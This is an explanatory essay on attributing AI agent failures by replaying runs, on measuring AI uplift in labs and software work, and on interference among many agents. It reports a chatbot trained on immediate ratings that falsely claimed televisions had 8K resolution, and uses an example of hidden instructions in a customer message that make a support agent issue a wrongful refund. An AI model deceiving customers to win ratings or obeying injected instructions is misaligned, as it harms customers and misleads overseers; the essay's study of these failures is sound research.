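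Labels can also make the decisive step too easy to find. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that always naming the last step is right 67% to 96% of the time on three sets of airline and retail tasks, more often than any trained method in the comparison. Agents in these tasks often fail by leaving something out, and the label tends to mark the point where the agent gave up. Much of one model's error came from using a different convention for which step is decisive. Explaining the labels' convention to it raised its accuracy from 41% to 85% on one set and from 5% to 31% on another.

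Failures that researchers create on purpose can also contain clues to where the error is. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) describes a set of runs in which inserting an error left no written reasoning after the faulty step. Picking the last step with written reasoning finds the error 99.7% of the time, without any understanding of what went wrong.

The best recent results on Who&When come from having a model predict how a corrected run would end. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to list suspicious steps, draw a graph of which steps depend on which, and write a corrected version of each step. A model then predicts the outcome of a run that uses the corrected steps up to some point and the original steps after it. A step becomes a candidate for the decisive error if correcting it, in addition to the steps before it, moves the predicted outcome furthest toward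 the right answer.

Averaged over six language models, DCFA finds the labelled step in 44.8% of the automatically generated systems' runs and 20.7% of the hand-built system's runs. The best scores by a single model are 53.2% and 24.1%. The automatically generated systems' runs average about 9 steps and the hand-built system's about 52, so accuracy is still low on the long runs, where help would be most useful. All six models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

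DCFA also takes about 300 seconds per diagnosis, compared with 15 seconds for reading the log once. A more basic weakness is that its imagined run reuses the later steps of the failed run, even though an agent that had received the right document at step 8 would probably have written something different at step 9.

### Running the agent again

The alternative is to make the correction and let the agent continue. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to produce labels automatically. A model that knows the right answer corrects the first step of a failed run, and the system reruns everything after it. If the run still fails, the model corrects the second step of the original run instead, continuing step by step until one correction leads to success. *AgenTracer* also inserts errors into successful runs and keeps the runs that then fail.

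This produced more than 2,000 labelled runs. A small model trained on them to find decisive errors beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by up to 18.18 percentage points on Who&When, and DeepSeek-R1 by about 12.21. However, the reruns are used only to create the training labels. Like the other models, the trained model predicts the decisive error from a log without testing it.

In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) try three small replacements for each step in a failed run and hold the step responsible if any of them leads to success. They report repairs for 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%), but they executed the repaired runs only for Python programming problems. For mathematics, web search and medical browsing, a model predicted whether the repair would work.

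On the programming problems, CausalFlow repaired 41.2% of failures, while asking the model to improve its own answer repaired 80.3%, though with larger edits. CausalFlow beat the simpler methods only on the three benchmarks where its own success was predicted rather than measured. The reported results for the programming problems are also inconsistent, since 523 passes and 488 failures add up to 1,011, but there were only 947 problems.

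Ma and colleagues built DoVer, a system that treats a model's reading of the log as a hypothesis and tests it. DoVer edits a plan or an instruction at the suspected step, keeps everything before that step and reruns the agents from there. This turned 18% of failures into successes on one set of web tasks, 28% on a set of general assistant tasks and 49% on a set of mathematics problems.

Even a real rerun can mislead, because an agent that acts at random sometimes succeeds on a second try. AgenTracer's published procedure reruns each step once and stops at the first success. If one rerun in ten succeeds by luck and the first ten steps are all irrelevant, the procedure has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of labelling one of them as decisive.

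Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, add a control for luck. They built a simulated back office for an online shop and collected 62 runs in which small agents had failed at tasks they failed repeatedly. Another model reads the failed run and names one step and one replacement action a′. A program restores the state s before that step, makes the replacement and lets the original agent continue five times. It then does the same with the agent's original action a. The score is

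success rate after a′ − success rate after a

This estimates Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a), the difference between the advantages of the two actions. The control is important here because 27.7% of the continuations succeeded when the researchers restarted runs at a random step without correcting anything.

Grok 4.7 did best of the 13 models, raising the success rate by 51.3 percentage points (95% interval 40 to 63). No difference between any two models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the ranking is weak evidence that one model is better than another. All 13 models found useful repairs, and the smallest gain was 32.3 points.

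Ranking the models by agreement with a label instead of by actual repair would have changed the order. If the label for each run is the step the other models chose most often, GPT-6 Astra ranks first, agreeing on 87% of the runs, but it ranks eighth by actual repair. Always choosing the last step also works poorly for repair. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2 when it could choose any step and 28.1 when the researchers made it choose the last one.

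The methods compare as follows:

| Method | Does the agent really run again? | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| DCFA | No, a model imagines the corrected run | Finds 44.8% of labelled steps in short runs and 20.7% in long ones |
| AgenTracer | Yes, to create training labels; the trained model only reads logs | Beats Gemini 2.5 Pro by up to 18.18 points |
| CausalFlow | Only for programming problems | Reports repairs for 42.7% of failures |
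| DoVer | Yes | Repairs 18% to 49% of failures |
| ReplayRCA | Yes, with the original action as a control | The best model raises success by 51.3 points |

The results in the last column measure different things, so they don't show which method is best. I would put more weight on ReplayRCA because it tests the repair and subtracts the effect of the agent's luck. But it uses only five continuations per action, so the score for a single run can have a standard error of about 32 points. Only the average over many runs is fairly precise.

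### Redrawing one action

Someone has to propose the correction in all these methods. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, instead lets the agent choose again, much as the advantage does. He treats a run as a structural causal model in which each action depends on everything the agent has seen, and tests step k like this:

1. Record what the agent saw before each action, what it did, what each tool returned and how the run ended.
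2. Keep every action before step k as recorded.
3. Draw a new action at step k from the same model with the same context.
4. Let the agent continue to the end, and repeat the redraw and the continuation many times.
5. Compare the share of bad outcomes with the outcome of the recorded run, and calculate a confidence interval.

Suppose a customer's message contains hidden instructions to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to grant the refund and issues it. If the agent made the decision again, it would follow the instructions 30% of the time, and it always carries out its decision.

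If we redraw the decision, the chance of a wrongful refund falls from 1 to 0.3. If we redraw only the last step, the chance stays at 1, because the agent has already decided. But if we redraw the lookup, the chance also falls to 0.3, even though the lookup was harmless. The agent then has to make every later choice again, including the decision, so the lookup gets credit for a drop that came from redrawing the decision.

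To address this, Shah picks the last step that still has a clear effect when redrawn, which he calls the point of commitment. Here, that step is the decision. In a simulated three-step run where the middle step determined the outcome, the method identified it.

I doubt that this rule works as well when an agent gets a last chance to catch its mistake. Suppose a final check would catch the wrongful refund 5% of the time. With twenty reruns, we would probably see it caught once or not at all, and under the rule we would attribute the failure to the original decision. With a thousand reruns, the small effect would be clear, and we would attribute the failure to the check. The answer would then depend on the number of reruns, when more data should only make us surer of it.

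Redrawing also misses habitual mistakes. If the agent gives in to such instructions every time, a fresh draw produces the same action, so the decision appears to have no effect. The advantage of an action that the agent always takes is zero for the same reason. To find these mistakes, we have to force a different action, as Canale and Soulis do.

Causal Agent Replay can do this too. Besides redrawing an action, it can force a particular one, replace a tool's result, edit the agent's history or switch to another model from some step onwards. Editing the history lets us test causes other than the agent's actions. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) describes an experiment in which Chen and colleagues moved a wrong claim, unchanged, from a model's own reasoning to a message from a user, a tool or a memory. The models then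 openly corrected it 23 to 93 percentage points more often. Compared with the experiment that added a sentence to a model's reasoning, this is closer to a direct test of whether models trust their own guesses too much.

### When a failure needs two mistakes

Testing one step at a time gives odd results when the steps interact. Suppose a run fails only if the agent both picks the wrong file to delete and skips the backup. The agent made both mistakes in the recorded run, and each has probability 0.3 when its step is redrawn.

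If we redraw one step and hold the other at its recorded mistake, the chance of failure falls from 1 to 0.3. Each step therefore has an effect of 0.7, and the two effects add up to 1.4. But redrawing both steps lowers the chance of failure to 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, a total effect of only 0.91. Adding the separate effects counts part of the improvement twice.

If we redraw the earlier step and let the run continue freely, the agent also redraws the later step, so the earlier one appears to have the whole effect of 0.91. The later step still has an effect of 0.7. The point-of-commitment rule identifies only the later step, although both were necessary for the failure.

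The Shapley value, from game theory, instead divides the total effect between the two mistakes. We start with both steps redrawn, put the recorded mistakes back one at a time and note how much each raises the chance of failure. We then average each mistake's increase over both orders.

- If we restore the first mistake and then the second, the chance rises from 0.09 to 0.3 and then to 1. The first step adds 0.21 and the second adds 0.7.
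- In the opposite order, the second step adds 0.21 and the first adds 0.7.

Each step's Shapley value is (0.21 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.455, and the two values add up to 0.91. In a simulation of this case with a third, irrelevant step added, Shah's program estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and about 0 for the third.

The Shapley value also handles a run that fails if either step goes wrong, when both did:

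| The run fails if | Effect of redrawing one step alone | Effect of redrawing both | Shapley value of each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both steps go wrong | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.455 |
| Either step goes wrong | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 |

In the second row, either mistake alone would have caused the failure, as with the two invoice approvals, so testing the steps separately assigns no blame to either. The Shapley value assigns each step half of the 0.49 because it also includes cases in which the other step has been redrawn.

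These values are shares of a total, unlike Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility, so they are convenient for dividing a reward. But two mistakes with equal shares weren't necessarily equally careless or easy to prevent.

Calculating them can also require strange runs, in which we redraw an earlier action but keep a later one as recorded. For example, if the redrawn action looks up a different order, the agent must still refund order 123, which it now has no reason to consider.

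### Does one decisive error exist?

Who&When gives a single answer by choosing the earliest decisive mistake. If a failure needed two mistakes, correcting either would prevent it, and Who&When chooses the first. If either mistake was enough to cause the failure, Who&When still chooses the first, but only because it assumes that correcting a mistake makes every later action correct too. In a real rerun, the agent could repeat the second mistake and still fail. When no single correction prevents a failure, DCFA chooses the step whose correction reduces the failure most. That doesn't help when either mistake was enough, because correcting only one changes nothing.

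Repeated attempts often produce this ambiguity. In one run that Ma and colleagues examined, the agents tried four times to find information on a website, first by scrolling and then through a calendar. The run failed only because every attempt failed, so correcting any one of them might have made the run succeed. Nine of the 14 uncertain labels involved more than one attempt. In five, the problem was in the interaction between agents, as when one agent told another to click a control that didn't exist and the other clicked something unrelated.

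A run from ReplayRCA shows the same thing with actual reruns. An agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries and failed because its email to the customer was missing something. Seven models each rewrote the email at step 43, and all five continuations of each rewrite succeeded, compared with one in five after the original email. Two other models had the agent look up an order at step 34, and three continuations in five succeeded, compared with none after the original action. Another model changed a refund at step 42, and all five continuations failed.

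The email and the lookup both seem to be good places to repair the same failure. When debugging, I think the company should usually ask which change would prevent the most failures at an acceptable cost, rather than look for a single true cause. The repair needn't be made where the trouble began. For example, improving the final check may fix more runs than improving the first plan.

### The cost of going back

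Testing every step takes a lot of compute. In a run of 60 steps, redrawing each step 20 times requires 1,200 continuations. Each continuation covers half the run on average, so together they use about as much compute as 600 full runs. Even then, if the true chance of failure after a redraw is 0.3, an estimate from 20 continuations has an uncertainty of about 0.2 either way.

The Shapley value takes even more computation, because 60 steps can form more than 10¹⁸ combinations. Shah therefore samples possible orders of the steps until the budget runs out.

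Having a model read the log and suggest a few steps to test takes less computation than testing every step. *VERSE* (2026), which used replays of recorded coding runs, reports that reading a log identifies the kind of failure far more reliably than the failing step. This suggests using a model to describe the problem and reruns to locate it.

Another way to reduce the work is to resample one decision without continuing the run. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a method that changes what the agent sees at one point and compares the resulting decisions. This avoids the random differences that build up later in a run. The comparison can show whether the change affects the decision, but not whether the decision affects the outcome.

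A rerun must also start from the right state. Several methods already rerun agents, including DoVer and Causal Agent Replay, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that none of them reports how often a restored run matches the live one. They tested this with tools that failed at random and a fixed program in place of a language model. They saved 24 states, restored several copies of each and compared what followed.

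The copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the live run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state left out the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers also saved and restored that position, every copy matched the live run.

The final result of the task was the same throughout, so checking only outcomes would have missed the problem. An exact match between a replay and the original run matters when we want to know what would have happened in that run with the same luck. To estimate an average effect, restored runs only need to have the same mixture of outcomes as live ones.

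To find the total effect of a mistake that has already changed the world, we have to go back to before the mistake, rather than edit only the agent's history. Suppose the agent refunds the wrong order. Deleting the refund from its context does not return the money, and it gives the agent a false picture of the account.

This is easy in a simulated shop, but no one can unsend a real email or undo a customer's reaction to it. Shah's demonstrations use imitation tools for this reason. The company could run its support agent on a copy of the database, but someone would still have to supply the customer's replies, and the result would depend on how realistic those replies were.

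When an action can't be safely repeated, the company can combine two tests instead. It can redraw the decision without carrying it out, to see how often the agent would choose differently. It can then run a randomised trial on new tickets to measure how much the other choice helps. On hard tickets, the agent would escalate in 80% of redraws, and escalating raises the chance of a solution by 0.2. Redrawing a decision to keep a hard ticket would therefore raise that chance by 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 on average, which matches in size the advantage of −0.16 for keeping it.

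## What does it mean for an agent to be useful?

Repairing an agent's mistakes raises its success rate, but the company also wants to know whether its customers do better with the agent than they would without it. Uplift is the difference between the outcome with an AI system and the outcome without it, for the same people and tasks:

uplift = E[Y | do(agent)] − E[Y | do(alternative)]

Y is the outcome we count, such as whether a ticket gets solved, and the alternative is what would happen without the agent.

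Suppose a new version of the support agent solves 80% of its tickets. If the company's staff would have solved 75% of the same tickets, the uplift is 5 percentage points. The company's records probably won't show this, because the agent tends to get the easy tickets. Here are some invented solution rates:

| | Easy tickets | Hard tickets | The agent's tickets (80% easy) | The staff's tickets (20% easy) |
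|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 90% | 40% | 80% | 50% |
| Staff | 85% | 35% | 75% | 45% |

The records contain only the agent's 80% on its tickets and the staff's 45% on theirs, a gap of 35 points. Differences in ticket difficulty, the same confounder as in the escalation log, account for 30 of those points. Such differences could even make a harmful agent look better than the staff.

The company could find the true figure by assigning tickets at random. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference, it would need about 1,100 tickets in each group. As with escalation, the trial would show only the average effect, not how many tickets the agent rescued or lost.

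### Compared with what?

An agent's uplift depends on the alternative it is compared with. If nobody else answers tickets at night and 20% of customers fix the problem themselves, the agent's uplift at night is 60 points. If it replaces a chatbot that solved 72% of tickets, the uplift is 8 points. Both figures are correct, but the first bears on whether to offer support at night and the second on whether to pay for an upgrade. Harm also depends on the alternative, so definitions of harm need a default.

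An agent's measured usefulness depends just as much on which outcome is chosen. If an agent solves no more tickets than the staff but answers in a minute instead of a day, it has no uplift in tickets solved but greatly reduces waiting time. If the staff spend the time they save on hard tickets, part of the benefit appears in tickets the agent never handled, so a comparison of only the agent's tickets will miss it.

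### Beginners in a laboratory

Language models outperform experts on several written tests of biological knowledge, and governments and AI companies worry that models could help untrained people make dangerous viruses. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much models help beginners in a real laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked on five tasks that represent the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without language models. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

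The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with the models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) succeeded. This is weak evidence that the models didn't help, because so few people in either group succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with the models and 18.8% without them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

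The intermediate results look better for the models. The group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In the cell task, 68.8% of that group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without models, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was significant. I trust this last comparison less because people decided whether to keep attending after they were randomly assigned, and having a model may have affected their decision.

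After seeing how few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all five tasks. They estimated that models make success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This suggests a modest benefit, though there may be none.

Such strong test scores led to so little because a written test measures the model's answer to an expert's question. In the laboratory, that answer affects the outcome only through a beginner, who has to ask the right question, notice mistakes and carry out the procedure by hand. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the DNA task. People with models first requested materials sooner than people without them, but they asked for the correct materials about as often.

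The group without models also had a strong alternative in YouTube, which both groups named as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. The trial therefore measures what mid-2025 models added to videos and search engines. The uplift over textbooks alone might be larger, and newer models might add more.

Between the second and eighth weeks, people without models became more convinced that a model would have helped them, while people with models became less convinced that one had helped.

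### Developers who won't work without AI

METR found a similar gap between belief and measurement among software developers. In early 2025, it recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed tasks from their own projects. METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), yet the developers believed AI had made them faster. On average, their estimates of AI's effect on task time were off by 40 percentage points.

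That result is now mainly of historical interest because the tools have changed so much. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true speedup is probably larger.

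The problem is that developers increasingly refused to work without AI. Some declined to take part, probably partly because the pay was $50 an hour instead of $150. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI.

Random assignment can't correct for this, because it happens only after a developer submits a task. Suppose 100 tasks would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves 5% of the time on 60 of them and 50% on the other 40, so the average saving is 23%. If developers hold back 30 of the 40 tasks where AI helps most, the average saving in the trial will be 11%. That figure is correct for the 70 tasks in the trial but understates the saving across all 100.

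This example assumes that developers can tell where AI will help them, and the first trial gives some reason to doubt it. If they hold back tasks where they expect a large speedup but wouldn't get one, the bias will be smaller. Statistical adjustment helps only a little, because the trial has no data on tasks that nobody submitted. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) obtained a speedup of about 20%, compared with 6% overall, by deliberately favouring high estimates for the missing tasks and developers, which shows how much selection could matter.

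The earlier result may have had a milder form of the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls holding back tasks that felt too important or daunting to do without AI.

The second trial also had problems after random assignment. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. This is more serious than holding tasks back, because the completed tasks in the two groups are no longer comparable. Other developers worked on something else while an agent ran, which made it hard to report how long a task had taken.

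### Faster work and more valuable work

AI also changes which tasks people choose to do. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about this between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was only 1.4x to 2x across three questions.

An invented example shows how both answers could be true. A developer used to spend 40 hours a week on core work. With AI, they spend 20 hours on core work, which AI doesn't speed up, and 20 hours on dashboards that would have taken 100 hours without it. They now do 120 hours' worth of work in 40, so they are three times as fast. But if dashboards that take an hour to build without AI are only 0.4 times as valuable as an hour of core work, the week is worth 20 + 40 = 60 hours of core work instead of 40, or 1.5 times as much. The speed figure includes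 80 hours saved on dashboards that the developer would never have built by hand.

The survey answers are guesses about a counterfactual, and METR warns that they may be too high. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and its own staff, who know about the earlier overestimates, reported the smallest gains in value. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could check public work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

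### Following a company over time

Observational studies don't require developers to give up AI, because they follow what people do anyway. The difficulty is that people choose when to start using it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review before it joins the main code.

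The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. But that increase includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company, and developers who took up AI early were already more productive.

He and his colleagues therefore compare each developer's output with their own past output, then compare that change with the change for coworkers whose AI use stayed the same over those months. This method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30 after starting to use AI, while a coworker whose AI use didn't change goes from 10 to 12. The developer's output grew by a factor of 1.5 and the coworker's by 1.2, so the estimated effect of AI is a factor of 1.5 / 1.2 = 1.25. This estimate is right if both developers' output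 would have grown by the same factor without the change in AI use.

By this method, the main estimate for April 2026 is a factor of 1.46. About 12% comes as soon as a developer starts using AI, and the rest builds up with use. The size is uncertain. Two other methods, which compare each adopter only with people who haven't yet adopted, give smaller average effects that aren't statistically significant, though they may understate a gain that grows over time.

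The estimate is reliable only if developers don't change their habits for other reasons in the month they adopt AI. He and his colleagues checked two such reasons. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, whereas it would have shrunk if developers had simply split their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

Reviewers took on most of the added work. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, which is somewhat reassuring, but this measure wouldn't detect code that is merely harder to maintain. The colleagues in the comparison also had to review the extra code,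 so one developer's AI use may have affected another's output, which the method doesn't account for.

This study and METR's first trial disagree less than they seem to. The trial measured how long developers took per task on projects they knew well, using tools from early 2025. The company study runs until 2026 and counts pull requests, so it includes extra work that people took on because AI made it easier. The gain was 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. The company also put no limit on spending for AI tools, and He and colleagues consider their estimates closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

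### From code to software that people use

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, follow the effect further using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They match each developer who adopts an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, because many people who seem not to use AI may be using it privately.

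Developers might adopt a tool just as they start a busy project, which would make any tool look effective. To check this, Demirer and colleagues applied their method to two products without AI. Developers who started a paid GitHub subscription were more active only briefly. Those who adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software, had a lasting 23% increase in commits, which are saved sets of changes. Agents that work alongside the developer raised commits by 109%, so a busy period is unlikely to explain most of the effect.

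The study covers three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. Together they raise commits by about 180%, but the number of projects a developer works on by only 50% and the number of releases by 30%. A release is a packaged version of a program for people to use. These are the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption:

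| Outcome | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, predicted | Agents working alongside the developer, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | (starting point) | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +54% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +30% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +19% | +65% |
| Projects | +14% | +13% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +9% | +20% |

The predictions come from a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with further human work, such as reviewing and testing. If the earlier stage produces x times as much and people do no more work than before, this stage produces

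(0.75 × x⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

times as much. The exponents correspond to an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for human work. Doubling the code raises the next stage's output by 43%, and even unlimited code raises it by only 59%. After five stages, most of the gain has gone. Demirer and colleagues chose the model's two parameters to fit these same figures, so the match doesn't prove that human work is the bottleneck. But the doubled load on reviewers at He and colleagues' company is what we would expect if it were.

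Other causes may also contribute. Agents tend to write wordy code, so the number of lines probably exaggerates how much they add. Releases take time, so some of the gain may arrive after the study's 30 weeks.

Here too, an agent's usefulness depends on what it is compared with. By the study's cumulative figures, a developer with autocomplete and an agent working alongside makes 2.4 times as many commits as one with no AI, but only about 1.7 times as many as one who already has autocomplete.

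The two observational studies also differ on why the gains grow. He and colleagues find that output rises with a developer's accumulated use of AI, though they can't separate this from improvements in the models. Demirer and colleagues looked at people who adopted Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, within three weeks of its release. Their gains rose sharply when a better model, Opus 4.5, came out, which suggests that the new model caused the rise. But these people had all been using the tool for about the same time, so growing experience could explain some of it. The cause matters to a company deciding whether to train its staff or wait for the next model.

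Demirer and colleagues also examine whether people use the extra software. The number of new apps in Apple's store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026. But total use of each month's new apps, measured by the number of ratings in their first three months, stayed flat. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%.

This could mean that the extra apps are poor or that people have no time to find them. Demirer and colleagues can't distinguish these explanations, but they conclude that the new apps haven't noticeably benefited consumers. I am less sure, because an app with nine ratings may be very valuable to its few users. App stores also leave out the software that companies write for themselves, which may provide much of the benefit.

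### When usefulness becomes the training target

A company that can measure usefulness will want to train its agent to be more useful. The quickest measure is a rating at the end of the conversation, but at that point the customer can only predict how things will turn out, and the agent can influence the prediction.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a shopping chatbot. A customer has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and has to ask the chatbot which products meet it. The customer scores −1 for buying a product that doesn't meet the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a suitable product, depending on the price. In the main experiment, the researchers used RLHF to train the chatbot on ratings given straight after the conversation. The ratings rose steadily while the customers' scores fell, eventually below zero. In one example,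 the chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

Their alternative is to simulate what happens after the purchase and show the result to the rater before asking for a rating. The simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot said about the product, so a false claim can no longer raise the rating by raising the customer's hopes. The researchers then tested chatbots trained in both ways on 200 people:

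| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual result (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People couldn't tell the chatbots apart until they learned what they had bought. Those who used the first chatbot did worse on average than if they had bought nothing.

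The experiment is good evidence that immediate ratings can drive training in the wrong direction, but it doesn't show how often this happens in commercial systems, where developers also use other training signals. The ratings used for training came from a larger language model rather than people, and the chatbots were small models. The participants weren't spending their own money, and they chose from fixed questions with prepared answers.

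Waiting for the outcome still doesn't measure uplift, because some customers would have found a good television without help. This makes no difference to training on a single ticket. What would have happened without the agent doesn't depend on which reply it sends, so the reply with the best outcome also has the highest uplift. But if the agent can choose its tickets, rewarding it for solved tickets will make it prefer customers who would have managed anyway, and rewarding it for uplift will make it prefer those who wouldn't.

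Rewarding uplift can also reward an agent for making returning customers dependent on it. Suppose customers can solve 60% of their problems alone and 80% with the agent, an uplift of 20 points. If the agent always fixes the problem without explaining how, customers may forget what they knew and solve only 40% alone. The uplift has then doubled to 40 points, although customers still solve 80% with the agent and are worse off whenever it's unavailable. The company can avoid rewarding this by measuring how many problems customers solve alone in a randomly chosen group who have never used the agent.

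## What changes when several agents act on the same world?

Comparing customers with and without an agent gives the right uplift only if one customer's agent doesn't affect other customers. This fails when customers compete. Suppose 200 customers want 100 appointment slots, and a customer with a booking agent is twice as likely to get one as a customer without. In a trial that gives agents to a random half, those 100 customers get 67 slots and the other 100 get 33, so the measured gain is 34 percentage points. If the company then gives everyone an agent, there are still only 100 slots, so half the customers get one, the same as before anyone had an agent.

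The random assignment worked properly, but the experiment had interference, meaning that treating one unit changes the outcomes of others. With no agents, every customer had a 50% chance of a slot. The agents raised their users' chance to 67% and lowered everyone else's to 33%, so half of the measured 34-point gain is a loss to the comparison group.

| Customers with an agent | Slots they win | Their success rate | Success rate of the others | Gap |
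|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 50% | – |
| 20 | 18 | 90% | 46% | 44 points |
| 100 | 67 | 67% | 33% | 34 points |
| 180 | 95 | 53% | 25% | 28 points |
| 200 | 100 | 50% | – | – |

The gap is still 28 points when 180 customers have agents, so the remaining 20 have a good reason to get one. Everyone may end up paying for an agent that leaves the average customer no better off.

A company deciding whether to offer agents to all its customers needs a different comparison:

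E[Y | do(everyone has an agent)] − E[Y | do(nobody has an agent)]

Interference can also hide a benefit. If one customer's agent reports a fault and the company repairs it for everybody, customers in the comparison group benefit too, so an ordinary trial understates the agent's effect.

### Trials that allow for interference

One remedy is to randomise whole groups that don't affect each other. If each of 40 cities has its own appointments, the company can give agents to every customer in 20 cities and to nobody in the other 20. The trial would correctly show no gain. The estimate would be less precise, though, because 8,000 customers in 40 cities may provide little more information than 40 separate observations if conditions differ a lot between cities.

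The company can learn more from a two-stage trial. It first decides at random whether none, half or all of each city's customers get agents, then randomly picks which customers get them in the half-covered cities. Comparing customers without agents in the half-covered cities with customers in the uncovered cities shows the 17-point loss. Comparing fully covered cities with uncovered ones shows that the total effect is zero.

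If there is only one pool of appointments, the company can switch the agents on and off for everyone on randomly chosen days. This works badly if the effects last into the next day. Customers who fail to get a slot on Monday will try again on Tuesday, so switching the agents on or off on Monday changes the competition for slots on Tuesday.

### When the other agents learn of a change

Even a trial across cities can miss how other people respond. A clinic that notices agents taking every slot within seconds may start allocating slots by lottery, and then an agent's speed no longer helps. A trial that ends before the clinic notices won't show this effect.

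Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, model such responses with causal games, which are causal influence diagrams with several agents, each with its own decisions and utility. The paper gives every variable an extra parent, called a mechanism variable, which represents the rule that produces the variable's value. The rule is the agent's policy if the variable is a decision, and otherwise the probabilities of the variable's values given its other parents.

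Arrows into a policy's mechanism variable show what the agent takes into account when it chooses that policy. These arrows can form a loop, because each agent's best policy may depend on the others'. To work out which policies result, Hammond and colleagues add an assumption about how agents choose. The usual assumption is that they play a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could do better by changing only its own policy.

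Their main example has a worker and a firm with an automated hiring system. The worker is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy. A job is worth 5 to the worker, and going to university subtracts 1 from a hard-working worker's payoff and 2 from a lazy worker's. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard-working person, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard-working one. The hiring system's only information about the worker is whether they went to university.

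In one equilibrium, half of the hard-working people and none of the lazy ones go to university. The system hires every graduate and 80% of the others. A hard-working person then gets 5 − 1 = 4 by going and 0.8 × 5 = 4 by not going, so neither choice is better. The average worker gets 4.

Now suppose a lottery sends a random half of all workers to university, whatever their temperament. Its effect depends on whether the firm finds out before it fixes the system's policy:

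| What the firm knows | What the hiring system does | Average for a worker |
|---|---|---|
| No lottery takes place | Hires all graduates and 80% of the others | 4 |
| It doesn't know about the lottery | The same | 0.5 × (5 − 1.5) + 0.5 × 4 = 3.75 |
| It learns about the lottery first | Hires everyone | 5 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 4.25 |

A firm that knows about the lottery learns nothing from a degree. Hiring a worker at random is worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5, while rejecting one is worth −0.5, so the system hires everybody. So the lottery harms workers if the firm doesn't know about it and helps them if it does.

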